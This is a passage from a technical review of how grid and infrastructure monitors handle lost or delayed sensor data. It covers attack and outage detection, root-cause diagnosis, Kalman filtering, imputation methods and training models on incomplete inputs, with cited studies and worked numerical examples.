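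Their remedy adds a second check. A model uses past accepted data to predict what a healthy sensor should measure now, and the method compares each sensor with this prediction and with similar sensors. In experiments on tracking moving objects, with an attacker who did not know the method, the estimates were about as good as if the system had known which sensors to ignore. The method may work less well on infrastructure data, because a substation often has only one instrument for a given quantity.

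### Learned detectors and their false alarms

Detectors trained on network traffic use many of the same signs as the simple checks, but can combine them. Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest on real IEC 104 traffic, cut into two-minute windows. In *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks*, Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026) studied GOOSE, a protocol for fast messages inside substations. They used two autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal data and raise an alarm when they reproduce an input badly. One used sequence-number features and the other timing features. They trained both on traffic from a working Spanish substation and tested them on laboratory attacks. The table gives their results for half-second windows.

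| Detector | Attack | Attack windows caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, IEC 104 | Blocked reports | 98% of 65 | 2.4% of normal windows |
| Random forest, IEC 104 | Changed values | 11% of 112 | 2.4% of normal windows |
| Autoencoder, sequence | Flooding (DoS) | 48 of 48 | 1 of 31,790 |
| Autoencoder, timing | Flooding (DoS) | 48 of 48 | 239 of 31,790 |
| Autoencoder, sequence | Suppressed messages | 7 of 7 | 4 of 127,200 |
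| Autoencoder, timing | Suppressed messages | 5 of 7 | 1,074 of 127,194 |

The detection rates for blocked and flooded traffic are high, but 2.4% of normal windows also trigger an alarm. With two-minute windows, that is about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift, and Hoque and colleagues say that a usable system would need far fewer. A year of continuous operation would produce some 6,300 false alarms, while a single ten-minute attack in that year would produce about five correct ones.

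In the GOOSE study, the sequence numbers gave far fewer false alarms than the timing, probably because they follow strict rules while timing varies in any network. But the proposed system raises an alarm if either autoencoder does, so it also raises all the timing model's false alarms. In the flooding test, that means at least 239 falsely flagged windows in a recording of about ten minutes. Lozano-Paredes and colleagues call a false-positive share below 5% acceptable, but that is hard to accept for a control room. The sequence model alone looks much more practical. However, the number of attacks was small, and a detector that catches seven out of seven could still have a true miss rate of 35%.

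Test scores also depend on how researchers divide their data. On a separate dataset with six kinds of traffic and measurements, Hoque and colleagues first split the time windows randomly between training and test data. The random forest scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed events and false alarms. When they trained on earlier data and tested on later data, it scored 0.88 on average, and 0.80 in a single test on the last quarter. A neural network that used several successive windows fell from 0.99 to 0.87. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-copies of the test cases in the training data. The IEC 104 results come from five-fold cross-validation and could be too favourable for the same reason.

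To detect sensors that send false values, they tested a method that learns the usual patterns among a grid's estimated states. On a simulated 118-bus grid, it detected all 50 attacks that shifted a voltage angle by 0.05 degrees per time step and 24 of 50 that shifted it by 0.02 degrees. It raised a false alarm in one of 90 undisturbed runs. A test for sudden changes detected 41 of the larger shifts and 7 of the smaller ones, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Each run lasted 40 steps, so if the estimator ran once a minute, the learned method would raise roughly one false alarm every two or three days and the other test more than two a day.

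For plain data loss, a utility should first find out whether a heartbeat, sequence or age check would have caught the same events as a learned detector. These checks need no training data, and an operator can see at once why they raised an alarm. A learned detector seems most useful for patterns that no single check covers.

### Finding the cause

Once an alarm is confirmed, the list of stopped streams is usually the quickest clue to its cause. Engineers can look for the smallest piece of equipment that all the missing streams use and no healthy stream does. If ten PMUs at one site are missing while the site's SCADA readings still arrive, the PMU concentrator is a more likely cause than the site's power supply.

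Tracing the path by hand takes time, especially when the path crosses several companies, and may fail if the problem doesn't recur. Hu and Cheng point out that every concentrator already detects which frames are missing, and they propose that each one save its loss counts and send them on with the data. If a substation's concentrator received 99.9% of its frames and the control centre received 90%, the loss occurred between them. Duplicate paths also help locate losses. Brazil's system receives PMU streams through both Rio de Janeiro and Brasília, and a frame that is missing from only one of them must have left the PMU.

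In Russia, a system with more than 1,300 PMUs and concentrators became too large for manual diagnosis. *Leveraging AI to Identify the Root Causes of PMU Data Latency* (Dubinin, Zhuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tracks loss, delay and dropped frames for each stream and node. A recurrent neural network flags unusual changes, and another module uses the map of connections to rank possible causes and show the degraded path. Engineers' feedback helps the tool adapt as the network changes.

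Location alone does not separate an attack from an accident. Other records narrow it down:

- Congestion usually makes delays grow before packets disappear, affects streams that share a link, and eases when traffic falls. Network logs should show what filled the link.
- Failed equipment takes out everything behind it and often leaves a restart, a hardware alarm or a long silence in the device's log.
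- Planned work matches an entry in the maintenance records, provided that somebody made one.
- An attack becomes more likely if there are unexplained logins or configuration changes, repeated restarts that nobody ordered, or outages at sites with nothing in common.

Loss rates and restarts can both mislead an operator trying to tell an attack from a fault. El Mrabet and Ranganathan cite an attack on a smart-meter network that cut packet delivery by only 10–20%, which could look like congestion on a chart of loss rates. A firewall can reboot repeatedly because it is faulty or because it is under attack.

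Suppose each of 30 sites loses its link once a month, independently of the others. Three of them would then fail in the same minute only about once in 40,000 years, so such an outage almost certainly has a common cause. That cause may be an attacker, a storm, a shared telephone company or the same software fault in identical devices. Engineers should therefore compare device models, software versions and time since the last restart, as well as the wiring.

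Maintenance records are useful only if they reach the control room in time. NERC's *ICCP Communication Failure Due to Firewall Patch Update* (2016) describes a routine patch that cut a transmission company's data links with other organisations for more than 30 minutes. The security team expected no effect on operations, so it announced the work only just before it began. The company believed the late notice made the outage worse. The patch also prevented staff from switching back remotely, so they had to travel to the backup control centre. A monitor that used data from neighbouring companies would have lost that data with almost no warning.

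### Responding before the cause is known

When measurements are lost or delayed, how the model is used should normally depend on which inputs are missing and how old the rest are, rather than on the cause. The model lacks the same inputs whether an attacker, a storm or a technician interrupted them, and diagnosis can take longer than the outage. In the March 2019 firewall attack, each interruption lasted less than five minutes, so a response that waited for a diagnosis would have come after the data were back.

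The cause matters more for later decisions, because it helps operators judge how long the gap will last and whether they can trust the data once the stream resumes. Evidence of an intrusion is the main reason to do more than the loss alone would justify, since an attacker who can block one stream may also be able to alter another that still looks healthy.

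## Estimating the measurements that did not arrive

Once a utility knows which measurements are missing, it can try to estimate them, so that a monitor built for complete inputs keeps working. The estimate can come from the sensor's earlier readings, from other sensors or from a model of the physical process. Each source requires an assumption about what happened during the gap, and the assumption becomes less likely to hold as the gap gets longer.

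### Holding and interpolating

Last-value hold assumes that nothing has changed since the last reading. It needs no training and adds no delay. How fast it goes wrong depends on the quantity. A simple model is the random walk, in which the quantity moves by an independent random amount at each step. If each step has variance q and the last reading had error variance P0, the error variance after n missed samples is

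P0 + n·q.

Suppose a sensor reads a tank's level once a minute with an error variance of 1 cm², and each missed reading adds q = 0.25 cm² to that variance. After 60 missed readings, the error variance is 1 + 60 × 0.25 = 16 cm², a standard deviation of 4 cm. In a long gap, the typical error grows with the square root of the gap's length, so the error doubles when the gap is about four times as long.

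Interpolation is more accurate than last-value hold but cannot be computed until the next reading arrives. With readings at minutes 0 and 60, the error is largest halfway between them, where its standard deviation is about 2 cm, half of what last-value hold reaches by the end of the gap. Because of the delay, interpolation is useful for archives and slow forecasts but rarely for alarms.

Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, tested holding the last value on data from MAST, a British fusion experiment. The models used 150 milliseconds of readings to predict the electric current in the plasma 100 milliseconds ahead. When half of all values were missing at random and read as zero, the error of an LSTM rose by 57%. Holding removed almost all of this increase. When the last 15 milliseconds of readings were missing, holding reduced the increase from 212%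 to 1.7%. With 30 milliseconds missing, the error still rose by 15%, and holding did not help with longer gaps, because earlier readings did not contain the new information in the missing ones. *Recover the lost Phasor Measurement Unit Data Using Alternating Direction Multipliers Method* (2017) similarly advises against holding PMU values through a long gap during a disturbance.

### Predicting with a Kalman filter

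A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the system's state and the estimate's error variance, and updates both at every time step. For a single quantity that changes by a factor a at each step, plus random noise of variance q, it works as follows:

1. Predict. The new estimate is a times the old one, and its error variance is P = a²·P_old + q.
2. Correct. When a measurement with noise variance R arrives, the filter moves the estimate towards it by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the difference. The error variance falls to (1 − K)·P.

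If no measurement arrives, the filter skips the second step. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, derived this rule by treating a missing measurement as one with infinite noise, which makes K zero. They showed that the resulting estimate has the lowest possible mean squared error, given which measurements arrived and their values. The proof assumes a linear system with normally distributed noise and a correct model.

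For a random walk, a is 1 and the prediction is the last estimate. During a gap, the filter behaves much like last-value hold, but it also calculates how uncertain the value has become. The filter does much better when the model includes a trend. In the earlier example of a grid running 0.05 Hz fast, a held phase angle was wrong by 18 degrees after one second. A filter that tracks both angle and frequency would keep advancing the angle. If its frequency estimate were off by 0.001 Hz, the angle would be wrong by only 0.36 degrees after one second, and by 21.6 degrees after a minute.

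The filter also recovers quickly. After an hour's gap in the tank example, K is about 0.94, so the first new reading removes most of the error. In normal operation K settles at about 0.39, and a simplified filter that always used this value would remove only 39% of the error with that reading. Each step takes very little computing, so a Kalman filter can run in real time. The filter has no fixed limit on gap length, but the uncertainty it reports is wrong if something the model leaves out, such as a burst pipe, happens during the gap.

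### How many measurements an unstable system needs

The factor a determines how uncertainty grows. The table starts from an error variance of 1 and uses q = 1.

| a | Behaviour of the quantity | Error variance after 10 missed samples | If the gap continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Drifts back to its usual level | 4.7 | Levels off at 5.3 |
| 1 | Random walk | 11 | Grows by 1 per sample |
| 1.2 | Runs away from its usual level | 123 | Grows by more than 44% per sample |

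For unstable systems, Sinopoli and colleagues proved that there is a critical arrival rate. If each measurement arrives with probability λ, independently of the others, the expected error variance stays bounded when λ is above the critical rate. At or below that rate, it grows without limit from at least some starting conditions. The critical rate is at least

1 − 1/a²,

where a is the size of the system's fastest-growing mode. With a single quantity, this lower bound is the exact critical rate. For a = 1.2 it is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31%.

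The formula follows from the two steps above because a missed sample multiplies the variance by a² and happens with probability 1 − λ, so the average variance can stay bounded only if (1 − λ)·a² is less than 1. In a simulation with a growth factor of 1.25 and a critical rate of 36%, the estimation error was about three orders of magnitude larger at arrival rates just below the threshold than just above it. For systems with several unstable modes, Sinopoli and colleagues could generally give only a range for the critical rate. Mo and Sinopoli worked on finding the exact value in *A Characterization of the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*.

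When losses come in bursts, an arrival rate above the threshold does not guarantee that the expected error variance stays bounded. If a gap ends at each step with probability r, it continues with probability 1 − r, so for a = 1.2 the same argument requires r to exceed 31%, which means gaps must average less than 3.3 samples. A link that delivers 90% of its data but has gaps averaging ten samples fails this test, although 90% is far above the critical rate for independent losses. Another paper with the same main title, *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, analyses a link that switches between good and bad periods and finds that the probability of very large error variances falls only as a power law.

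A few extremely long gaps can make the average error variance infinite, so the average is a poor guide to an ordinary day. Shi, Epstein and Murray (2010), in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network*, instead studied the probability that the error variance stays below a chosen limit, which seems more useful to an operator. The critical rate matters mainly for equipment that would be unstable without control. Tank-level estimates and demand forecasts have no such threshold, but a long gap can still make them useless.

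### Filling gaps from related sensors

Voltages across a grid rise and fall together, so a missing one can be estimated from the others. If site B's voltage always changes twice as much as site A's, and A's has just dropped by 0.04, B's missing reading should show a drop of 0.08. Low-rank matrix completion applies this idea to hundreds of channels. It arranges the data in a table with one row per channel and one column per instant, and looks for the few independent patterns that explain the values present. The number of patterns is the table's rank. Minimising the rank directly is computationally very hard, so many programs instead minimise the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern.

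PMU data suit this method well because they contain few independent patterns. Yi gives an example in a talk on recovering PMU data, using 37 voltage and current phasors from six PMUs in New York during a generator trip. But the method cannot fill in an instant when every channel is missing. According to *Non-Convex Optimizations for Machine Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2023), a table of rank r needs at least r values in every row and every column. Enough values may remain when one PMU fails, but the failure of a regional concentrator may leave too few.

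A Hankel matrix avoids this problem by stacking time-shifted copies of a signal. For example, a swing that fades as 16, 8, 4, ?, 1 gives the rows (16, 8, 4), (8, 4, ?) and (4, ?, 1). Each row is half the one above, so the missing value must be 2. The 2023 work uses this structure across many channels and can recover values that all of them lost at once. *A Low Rank Framework of PMU Data Recovery and Event Identification* also reports recovery when all channels fail together "for some time". But the signal has to follow the same pattern across the gap. If a second fault starts and ends while no channel is delivering data, the pattern before and after the gap contains no record of it.

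Yang, Ghasemkhani and colleagues (2021), in *A Regularized Tensor Completion Approach for PMU Data Recovery*, designed a method for consecutive losses across several streams. They point out that recovered values may violate the laws of electric circuits. Their method arranges the data in a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions (for example PMU, type of measurement and time), and adds Kirchhoff's laws and the relations between the three phases as constraints. These constraints can rule out impossible combinations of voltages and currents, but they alone cannot show whether the grid was calm or faulted during the gap, because Kirchhoff's laws hold in both cases.

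Methods that process data in blocks have to wait for a full block before they can estimate missing values. *Online PMU Missing Value Replacement via Event-Participation Decomposition* (Foggo and Yu, 2021) presents a method for live use that treats each PMU's response to an event as the product of two factors. The participation factor describes how strongly the PMU usually responds to events and is estimated from past data. The other factor is the strength of the current event, estimated from all the other PMUs. If a PMU usually responds 1.5 times as strongly as the rest and the estimated event strength is 0.10, its estimated change is 0.15. The calculation is very fast, and Foggo and Yu tested it on real grid events. The method should handle a long gap at one PMU as long as the others keep reporting, but it will miss a local fault that hardly affects them.

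### Learned reconstruction

Neural networks can learn more complicated relationships between sensors, but they need training data that resemble the outage. Recurrent networks predict the next values in a sequence from earlier ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM to predict the readings of PMUs under a DoS attack from correlated PMUs in a simulated 118-bus grid. They also optimised the placement of the PMUs, because a lost sensor's readings can be estimated only if a related sensor still works. Recurrent networks work less well when their input history is incomplete. Errors can also build up over a long gap when the networks use their own predictions as inputs.

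A denoising autoencoder learns to reconstruct a complete set of readings from a damaged one. *Deep-Learning Based Denial-of-Service Resilient Framework for Wide Area Situational Awareness* (2023) used one to reconstruct PMU data while DoS attacks blocked connections between PMUs and their concentrator. The researchers tested it on a nine-bus grid, with a real-time simulator connected to physical PMUs, a concentrator and network switches, and on field data from northern India. The reconstructed values kept the system-wide picture available to operators during grid disturbances. Chawla (2022), in *Cyber-Attack Resilient Design of Wide Area Measurement Systems in Smart Grid*, describes test cases that include a line trip, a load switching on and line faults during long, severe attacks. The hardware makes the test more realistic than deleting values from a file, but a nine-bus grid has far fewer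 sensors and possible loss patterns than a national one.

Generative models learn to produce realistic data. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to generate data and another to distinguish them from real data. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the known measurements. *Detection and Imputation based Two-Stage Denoising Diffusion Power System Measurement Recovery* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares such models on simulated SCADA data sampled every 15 minutes. The training data cover 2022 and the test data cover the first half of 2023, with 1–50% of the data affected. The table gives the weighted typical error in the recovered grid state. "Scattered" losses occur at random, and "continuous" ones remove particular channels for a period.

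| Method | 30 buses, scattered | 30 buses, continuous | 118 buses, scattered | 118 buses, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.35 | 2.20 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Low-rank completion | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GAN | 3.11 | 2.51 | 3.12 | 3.48 |
| Diffusion model | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The diffusion model was the most accurate, but the older low-rank method was much more accurate than both the LSTM and the GAN. On a 57-bus grid with scattered measurement losses, the low-rank method tied with the diffusion model.

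The December 2025 study *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning* reported the opposite result for low-rank completion. Its neural network links buses that have PMUs directly to each other, skipping those without. It combines each PMU's recent history, its neighbours' readings and a rough low-rank estimate, and relies more on the estimate when both history and neighbours are missing. The researchers simulated a 145-bus grid with 27 PMUs at 50 samples a second. They removed 30% of the data at random and added 30 outages of 300 samples (six seconds) each on more than half of the PMUs, which brought the total loss to 60%.

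| Method | Mean squared percentage error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 1.06% | 0.019 |
| GAN | 1.59% | 0.026 |
| LSTM | 2.30% | 0.055 |
| GRU | 2.37% | 0.030 |
| Low-rank optimisation | 54.13% | 0.674 |

Low-rank completion probably did so badly because each case covered only eight time steps and more than half of the values were missing, which often left too few values in a row or column. The ranking of methods under one loss pattern evidently does not hold under another.

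The graph network's result also needs some caution. The researchers collected voltages after each fault had cleared, and all of them were between 0.95 and 1.05 of the normal value. If the errors are in the same units, always guessing 1.00 would never be wrong by more than 0.05, so even the best typical error of 0.019 is not small. The training and test data also had the same loss rate. When the researchers shifted the timing of the data collection, the network's percentage error rose to about 157%, and it fell to about 3% only after the model adapted over 8,000 time steps, or 160 seconds. If the grid changes suddenly during an outage, the network's estimates could therefore be inaccurate until it adapts.

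Learned methods can run in real time at modest data rates. In *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured 41.4 milliseconds per window for a diffusion model on one processor core, which is fast enough to keep up with about 24 streams that each send one reading a second. A PMU that sends 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds between them, so the same core could not recalculate the window for every frame.

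### Accurate values and correct decisions

Reconstruction error measures how close the estimated readings are to the true ones. It can be a poor guide to whether the monitor's decision is still right, which is what an operator needs to know.

In Gupta's fusion data, the goal was to raise an alarm before a disruption, a sudden loss of control over the plasma. With complete data, the LSTM's predictions triggered an alarm in time for 26 of 50 disruptions. When the last quarter of each window was missing and read as zero, the LSTM caught none. Filling the gap with each channel's average raised the count to all 50, and last-value hold raised it to 48. But in a related test with the last half of the window missing, the predicted current was less accurate with averages than with zeros.

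Gupta recommends that utilities using such models evaluate prediction and alarms separately, which is sound advice. But data with filled gaps cannot contain more information than the complete data, so a rise from 26 detections to 50 is suspicious. The average values may have pushed the prediction below the alarm threshold every time. All 50 test runs ended in a disruption, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

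Park and colleagues did count them. They used 38 channels of computer-server measurements, with 40% of each window missing in blocks. The table shows results for anomalous points missing from 25–50% of the overlapping windows that covered them.

| Treatment of the gaps | Anomalous points detected | False alarms on normal points |
|---|---|---|
| Left as zeros | 34% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary diffusion imputation | 74% | 5.6% |
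| Imputation trained with the detector | 78% | 3.7% |

Both kinds of imputation helped here, but another learned imputer, TIMBA, did not. With TIMBA, the detector caught 82% of anomalous points, but two out of three alarms were false, and its combined score was worse than with no imputation.

The study also shows that detection can remain almost as good when the model's output becomes much less accurate. When the researchers cut the diffusion model from ten noise-removal steps to two, its mean squared error on readings that had never been missing rose from 1.96 to 63. The detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms, fell only from 0.75 to 0.70. A good detection score therefore does not mean that the filled values are accurate enough to show to an operator or to use in a state estimator.

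What matters most to a monitor's users is how lost data and imputation affect its answers. In a thesis on power grids, Chawla compared an event classifier's answers without an attack, with a DoS attack on one PMU, and after two simpler machine-learning methods had filled the gap. The classifier distinguished normal operation, short circuits, line outages and generator outages. Software for this kind of test is becoming easier to find. *ImputeGAP* (2025), a library of imputation methods for time series, includes tools that measure how imputation affects later tasks such as forecasting.

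### How an estimate can hide an event

Most learned imputers are trained to minimise the mean squared error, so they estimate a missing value as the average of the plausible values. If nearly all the training data come from normal operation, that average is a normal value. Park and colleagues point out that such an imputer pulls the surviving part of a partly recorded anomaly back towards normal as well. It can also leave unnatural jumps at the edges of a gap in healthy data, which cause false alarms.

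Averaging can hide an event even if the imputer's training data included faults. Suppose a missing voltage is normally 1.00 and falls to 0.70 in a fault, and the neighbouring sensors imply a 60% chance of a fault. The estimate with the lowest mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.82, which is not the voltage in either case. A monitor that raises an alarm below 0.80 would not raise one here, although a fault is more likely than not. If a model instead generated many possible values, about 60% of them would be 0.70, and the monitor could report that share as the chance of a fault.

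Filled values can also make later checks less sensitive, because an estimate calculated from neighbouring sensors will agree with those sensors and pass a consistency check.

Training the imputer with artificial anomalies can reduce the problem. Park and colleagues added them to half of the training examples. The imputer learned to keep the detector's score on normal examples close to its score on complete data, and to raise the score on anomalous ones. In one comparison, this training and a related change together raised the F1 score from 0.31 to 0.77. The benefit depended on having related sensors. It was largest with all 38 channels and no longer statistically significant with three or fewer. One of the three detectors tested showed no benefit, nor did three of the four datasets. When training put too much weight on raising the scores of anomalies, the imputer raised the scores of normal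 data as well.

Pei and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 simulated grid events and tested it on two line trips that happened one second into a 12-second gap in some channels. The recovered values for one generator gradually approached the true ones, even though the event took place entirely within the gap. This was possible because other channels still carried traces of the event. No method can recover a measurement that never arrives if no other sensor responds to the event, and Park and colleagues explicitly exclude that case from their results. In their main test, each overlapping window had its own gaps, so every anomalous point was visible in at least a quarter of its windows, whereas a real outage removes a reading from all of them.

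Rules about plausible values need similar care. *TSGuard* (2026) describes a system for environmental sensors that uses only past and present readings. The system checks each estimate against physical limits and nearby sensors, and calculates a fallback value if the estimate breaks a rule. In the paper's example, a sensor suddenly reports 74°C just before a neighbouring sensor stops reporting. The high reading could be a malfunction or the start of a wildfire. A rule that rejects impossible temperatures is useful here, but if it also rejects unusual ones, it could remove evidence of the fire.

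### Uncertainty bands, labels and time limits

A monitor can avoid some of these errors by using a range instead of a single filled value. In the tank example, suppose the last reading was 3.00 metres and the low-level alarm is at 2.90. After 60 missed readings, the 95% range is 2.92 to 3.08 metres, so "no alarm" is still a reasonable answer. After about 100, the lower end reaches 2.90, and the monitor should report the alarm state as unknown. When several inputs are missing, the monitor can try many plausible combinations of their values and check whether its decision changes.

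If q comes from normal operation, the range does not account for a burst pipe. If a burst lowered the level by 2 cm a minute, the tank could reach the alarm level in five minutes instead of 100. The longer limit may be acceptable for a routine display, but a monitor meant to detect bursts needs the shorter one. A utility should therefore base the maximum gap on the fastest event the monitor has to detect, and use error growth under normal operation only for tasks where such events don't matter. Park and colleagues suggest conformal prediction to put bounds on filled values, but bounds calibrated on short, scattered gaps may fail in a long outage.

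Every estimated value also needs a label that stays with it and gives the method, the age of the last real reading and the estimated error variance. Operators' displays can show estimates in a different colour, and archives can store them separately so that nobody later trains a model on them as if they were measurements. A state estimator can use the variance in the label. If it weights each reading by one divided by its error variance, the tank estimate after an hour would get a sixteenth of the weight of a fresh reading. Even that may be too much if the estimate came from sensors that the estimator already uses, because it would count the same evidence twice.

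### Using late data

Sinopoli and colleagues treat a long delay as equivalent to a loss in a control system, because the value arrives after the controller has had to act. A monitor can still use it, provided that the concentrator or another program keeps late values instead of discarding them. The usual way is to save past estimates and go back:

1. Find the saved estimate for the time in the late reading's time stamp.
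2. Correct that estimate with the reading.
3. Repeat the later predictions and corrections up to the present.

Suppose the tank's level readings have been missing for 60 minutes, so the estimate's error variance is 16 cm², and a reading taken eight minutes ago arrives. The variance eight minutes ago was 14 cm². The reading, which has a variance of 1 cm², reduces it to 14/15, or 0.93 cm². The eight minutes since then add 8 × 0.25 = 2 cm², so the variance is now 2.93 cm² and the standard deviation has fallen from 4 cm to 1.7 cm. Treating the reading as new would leave out eight minutes of possible change and underestimate the standard deviation at less than 1 cm.

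Late data also improve estimates of the past. Smoothing revises earlier estimates using later measurements and can show that an event took place during a gap. Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that a short delay may be worth accepting if the expected measurement would greatly reduce the uncertainty. A monitor can also give a provisional answer at once and revise it when the data arrive. It should then rerun its classifier on every window that contained estimated values and report any event it finds with the original time, so that operators do not mistake it for a new one. The utility should also keep the provisional answer, because investigators will need to know what information the monitor and operators had at the time.

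A utility can continually check its gap-filling method on real outages by comparing readings that arrive late with the estimates used in their place. This check probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat, because late readings tend to come from milder interruptions than readings that never arrive.

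## Training models to work with incomplete inputs

A model can also work directly with the measurements that arrived, but its weights then have to depend on which inputs are missing. In the earlier two-sensor example, the best weight on sensor 2 was 1 while sensor 1 worked and 0.1 after sensor 1 failed. A model can learn such differences only from training data with gaps. Recordings of real outages are scarce, so designers usually create the gaps by deleting values from complete recordings.

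### Masks and ages as inputs

The simplest method fills each gap with a fixed value, gives the model the mask as extra inputs, and trains it as usual. This should reduce accuracy on complete data only slightly, because the mask inputs are then all zero and the model can use the same weights as it would without them. However, the method doubles the number of inputs, so the model needs more training data, and it works reliably only for loss patterns like those in training.

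A mask does not distinguish a reading lost a moment ago from one lost ten minutes ago. Many models for time series therefore also receive the age of each measurement. Much of this work goes back to GRU-D, a recurrent network designed for hospital records. When an input is missing, GRU-D uses

g × (last reading) + (1 − g) × (average reading), with g = exp(−max(0, w × age + b)).

The network learns w and b for each input during training, and it fades its internal state in a similar way. Suppose w is 0.1 per sample, b is zero, and the last voltage before a gap was 0.70, against an average of 1.00. After ten samples g is 0.37, so the network uses 0.89. During a long gap, the voltage it uses therefore drifts slowly from the fault value towards normal, and the network has to learn from the mask that this is not a recovery. It cannot learn that from training data with only short gaps.

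### Deleting inputs at random

Some designers delete inputs at random in training but give the model no mask. Training then has to find one set of weights that works tolerably whether or not an input is missing. This compromise reduces accuracy. For the two-sensor example, the table gives the mean squared error of the best linear model at several deletion rates.

| Sensor 1 deleted in training | Error with both sensors | Error with sensor 1 lost |
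|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1% of records | 1.01 | 8.58 |
| 10% of records | 1.22 | 3.72 |
| 50% of records | 1.67 | 1.97 |
| Any of these rates above zero, with a mask and enough data | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Without a mask, protecting the model against the loss makes it less accurate on complete data. A 1% deletion rate, which might match the network's normal losses, gives almost no protection. The last row assumes a model that can multiply the mask by a measurement.

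Zhou and colleagues explain the effect for linear regression. Deleting each input with probability m during training and scaling up the rest to compensate is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared weights, proportional to m/(1 − m). The penalty favours spreading weight over sensors that measure the same thing. For two identical sensors, replacing weights of 1 and 0 with 0.5 and 0.5 reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5.

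Uneven deletion can do the opposite. In another of their examples, two sensors measure the same quantity, but in training the first is almost always missing and the second almost never is. The model puts nearly all its weight on the second. If the second sensor then fails and the first works, the model does no better than guessing the mean, even though the first sensor provides all the information needed.

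Training should also delete inputs in the groups in which they fail. In the classifier that Ozdagli and colleagues tested, each PMU supplied 29 inputs. If training deletes each input independently with a probability of 10%, all 29 will practically never disappear together, as they would when a PMU fails. A better procedure picks a device or site, a starting time and a duration from the utility's outage logs, deletes everything the device or site would have sent in that period, and inserts the same filler as the live software.

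### Separate models for common patterns

A utility can avoid the compromise by training one model for each pattern of missing devices and switching between them. The model for complete data is unchanged, so its accuracy does not suffer. The number of patterns determines whether this is feasible. With 20 devices there are 2^20 patterns, but only 211 of them have at most two devices missing (one with none, 20 with one and 190 with two).

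| Devices missing | Patterns | Training time at one minute per model |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 21 | 21 minutes |
| At most two | 211 | 3.5 hours |
| At most three | 1,351 | 22.5 hours |
| Any number | 1,048,576 | 2 years |

Two missing devices are therefore easy to cover, and three are manageable. A site failure may disable five devices at once, which none of the 211 models covers, but adding a few models for whole sites takes little work. The count assumes that each device fails as a unit, and it grows much faster if individual inputs can fail separately. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, call retraining for every combination optimal but impractical. Their wind forecasts use 24 measurements, which can go missing in 16.8 million combinations.

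An older study of grid stability suggests how well models for small sets of PMUs can do. In *A Learning Scheme for Microgrid Reconnection*, Lassetter, Cotilla-Sanchez and Kim (2016) simulated two test grids under many load conditions. For each set of PMUs, they trained a classifier to predict whether a separated part of the grid could safely reconnect, which is a form of security assessment.

| Grid | PMUs used | Stable reconnections recognised | Unstable reconnections recognised |
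|---|---|---|---|
| 73 buses | All buses | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| 73 buses | 2 or 3 (ten sets) | 90.1–94.3% | 85.6–87.6% |
| 2,383 buses | 30 | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| 2,383 buses | 8 to 16 (six sets) | 88.4–95.8% | 95.3–96.3% |
| 2,383 buses | 4 (two sets) | 96.0–96.3% | 94.3–95.1% |

Some small sets of PMUs did slightly better than the full set. Lassetter and colleagues attribute this to limited training data, which makes a classifier harder to train when some inputs add little information. They suggest that a utility could give a few PMUs extra protection and rely on those during an attack. But they chose each set in advance, mostly from PMUs near the points of reconnection, and never removed a PMU from a classifier already in use. The results therefore support having separate models ready, but don't show how a single model performs when it loses an input.

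*Detecting Attacks and Estimating States of Power Grids from Partial Observations* (Zhai, Moradi and Lai, 2025) uses machine learning to detect a local attack on a transmission line when only a small part of the grid is observed. A detector designed for few sensors may be more vulnerable to losing one, since it has fewer others to rely on.

### Models that skip absent sensors

Attention models and graph neural networks can accept a varying number of sensors, so missing readings don't have to be filled in. An attention model gives each reading a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. Suppose three voltage sensors have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first fails, the model leaves it out and rescales the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4. If all three voltages are close to 1.00, the average stays close to 1.00. Replacing the missing reading with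 zero and keeping its weight of 0.5 would roughly halve the average.

Rescaling keeps an average at the right level, but it cannot restore the difference between two sensors' readings when one is missing. A leak detector that has lost its outflow meter must learn a different calculation from training examples in which that meter is missing. The graph-based state estimators described earlier also leave missing measurements out. Leaving them out does not necessarily reduce accuracy on complete data, but both designs may be inaccurate when measurements are missing in a pattern that was not in the training data.

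### Voting among models with different sensors

An ensemble can limit the influence of each device. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes a method that divides the inputs into non-overlapping groups, trains a small model on each group, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A changed input can then affect only one vote. Their example is a sensor network, where an attacker who controls one sensor can alter its readings both in training and in use.

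Suppose nine models, each with its own device, vote 7 to 2 for "fault". An attacker who changes one device's data can switch at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 5 by 2. Changing two devices cannot reverse the answer, because the vote is still at least 5 to 4, but changing a third could. If a device is missing and its model does not vote, the lead shrinks by at most 1, so the answer survives the loss of any four devices with a vote of at least 3 to 2. This extra protection requires software that detects the loss. If the software fills the gap with zeros and lets the model vote, the guarantee covers only two devices.

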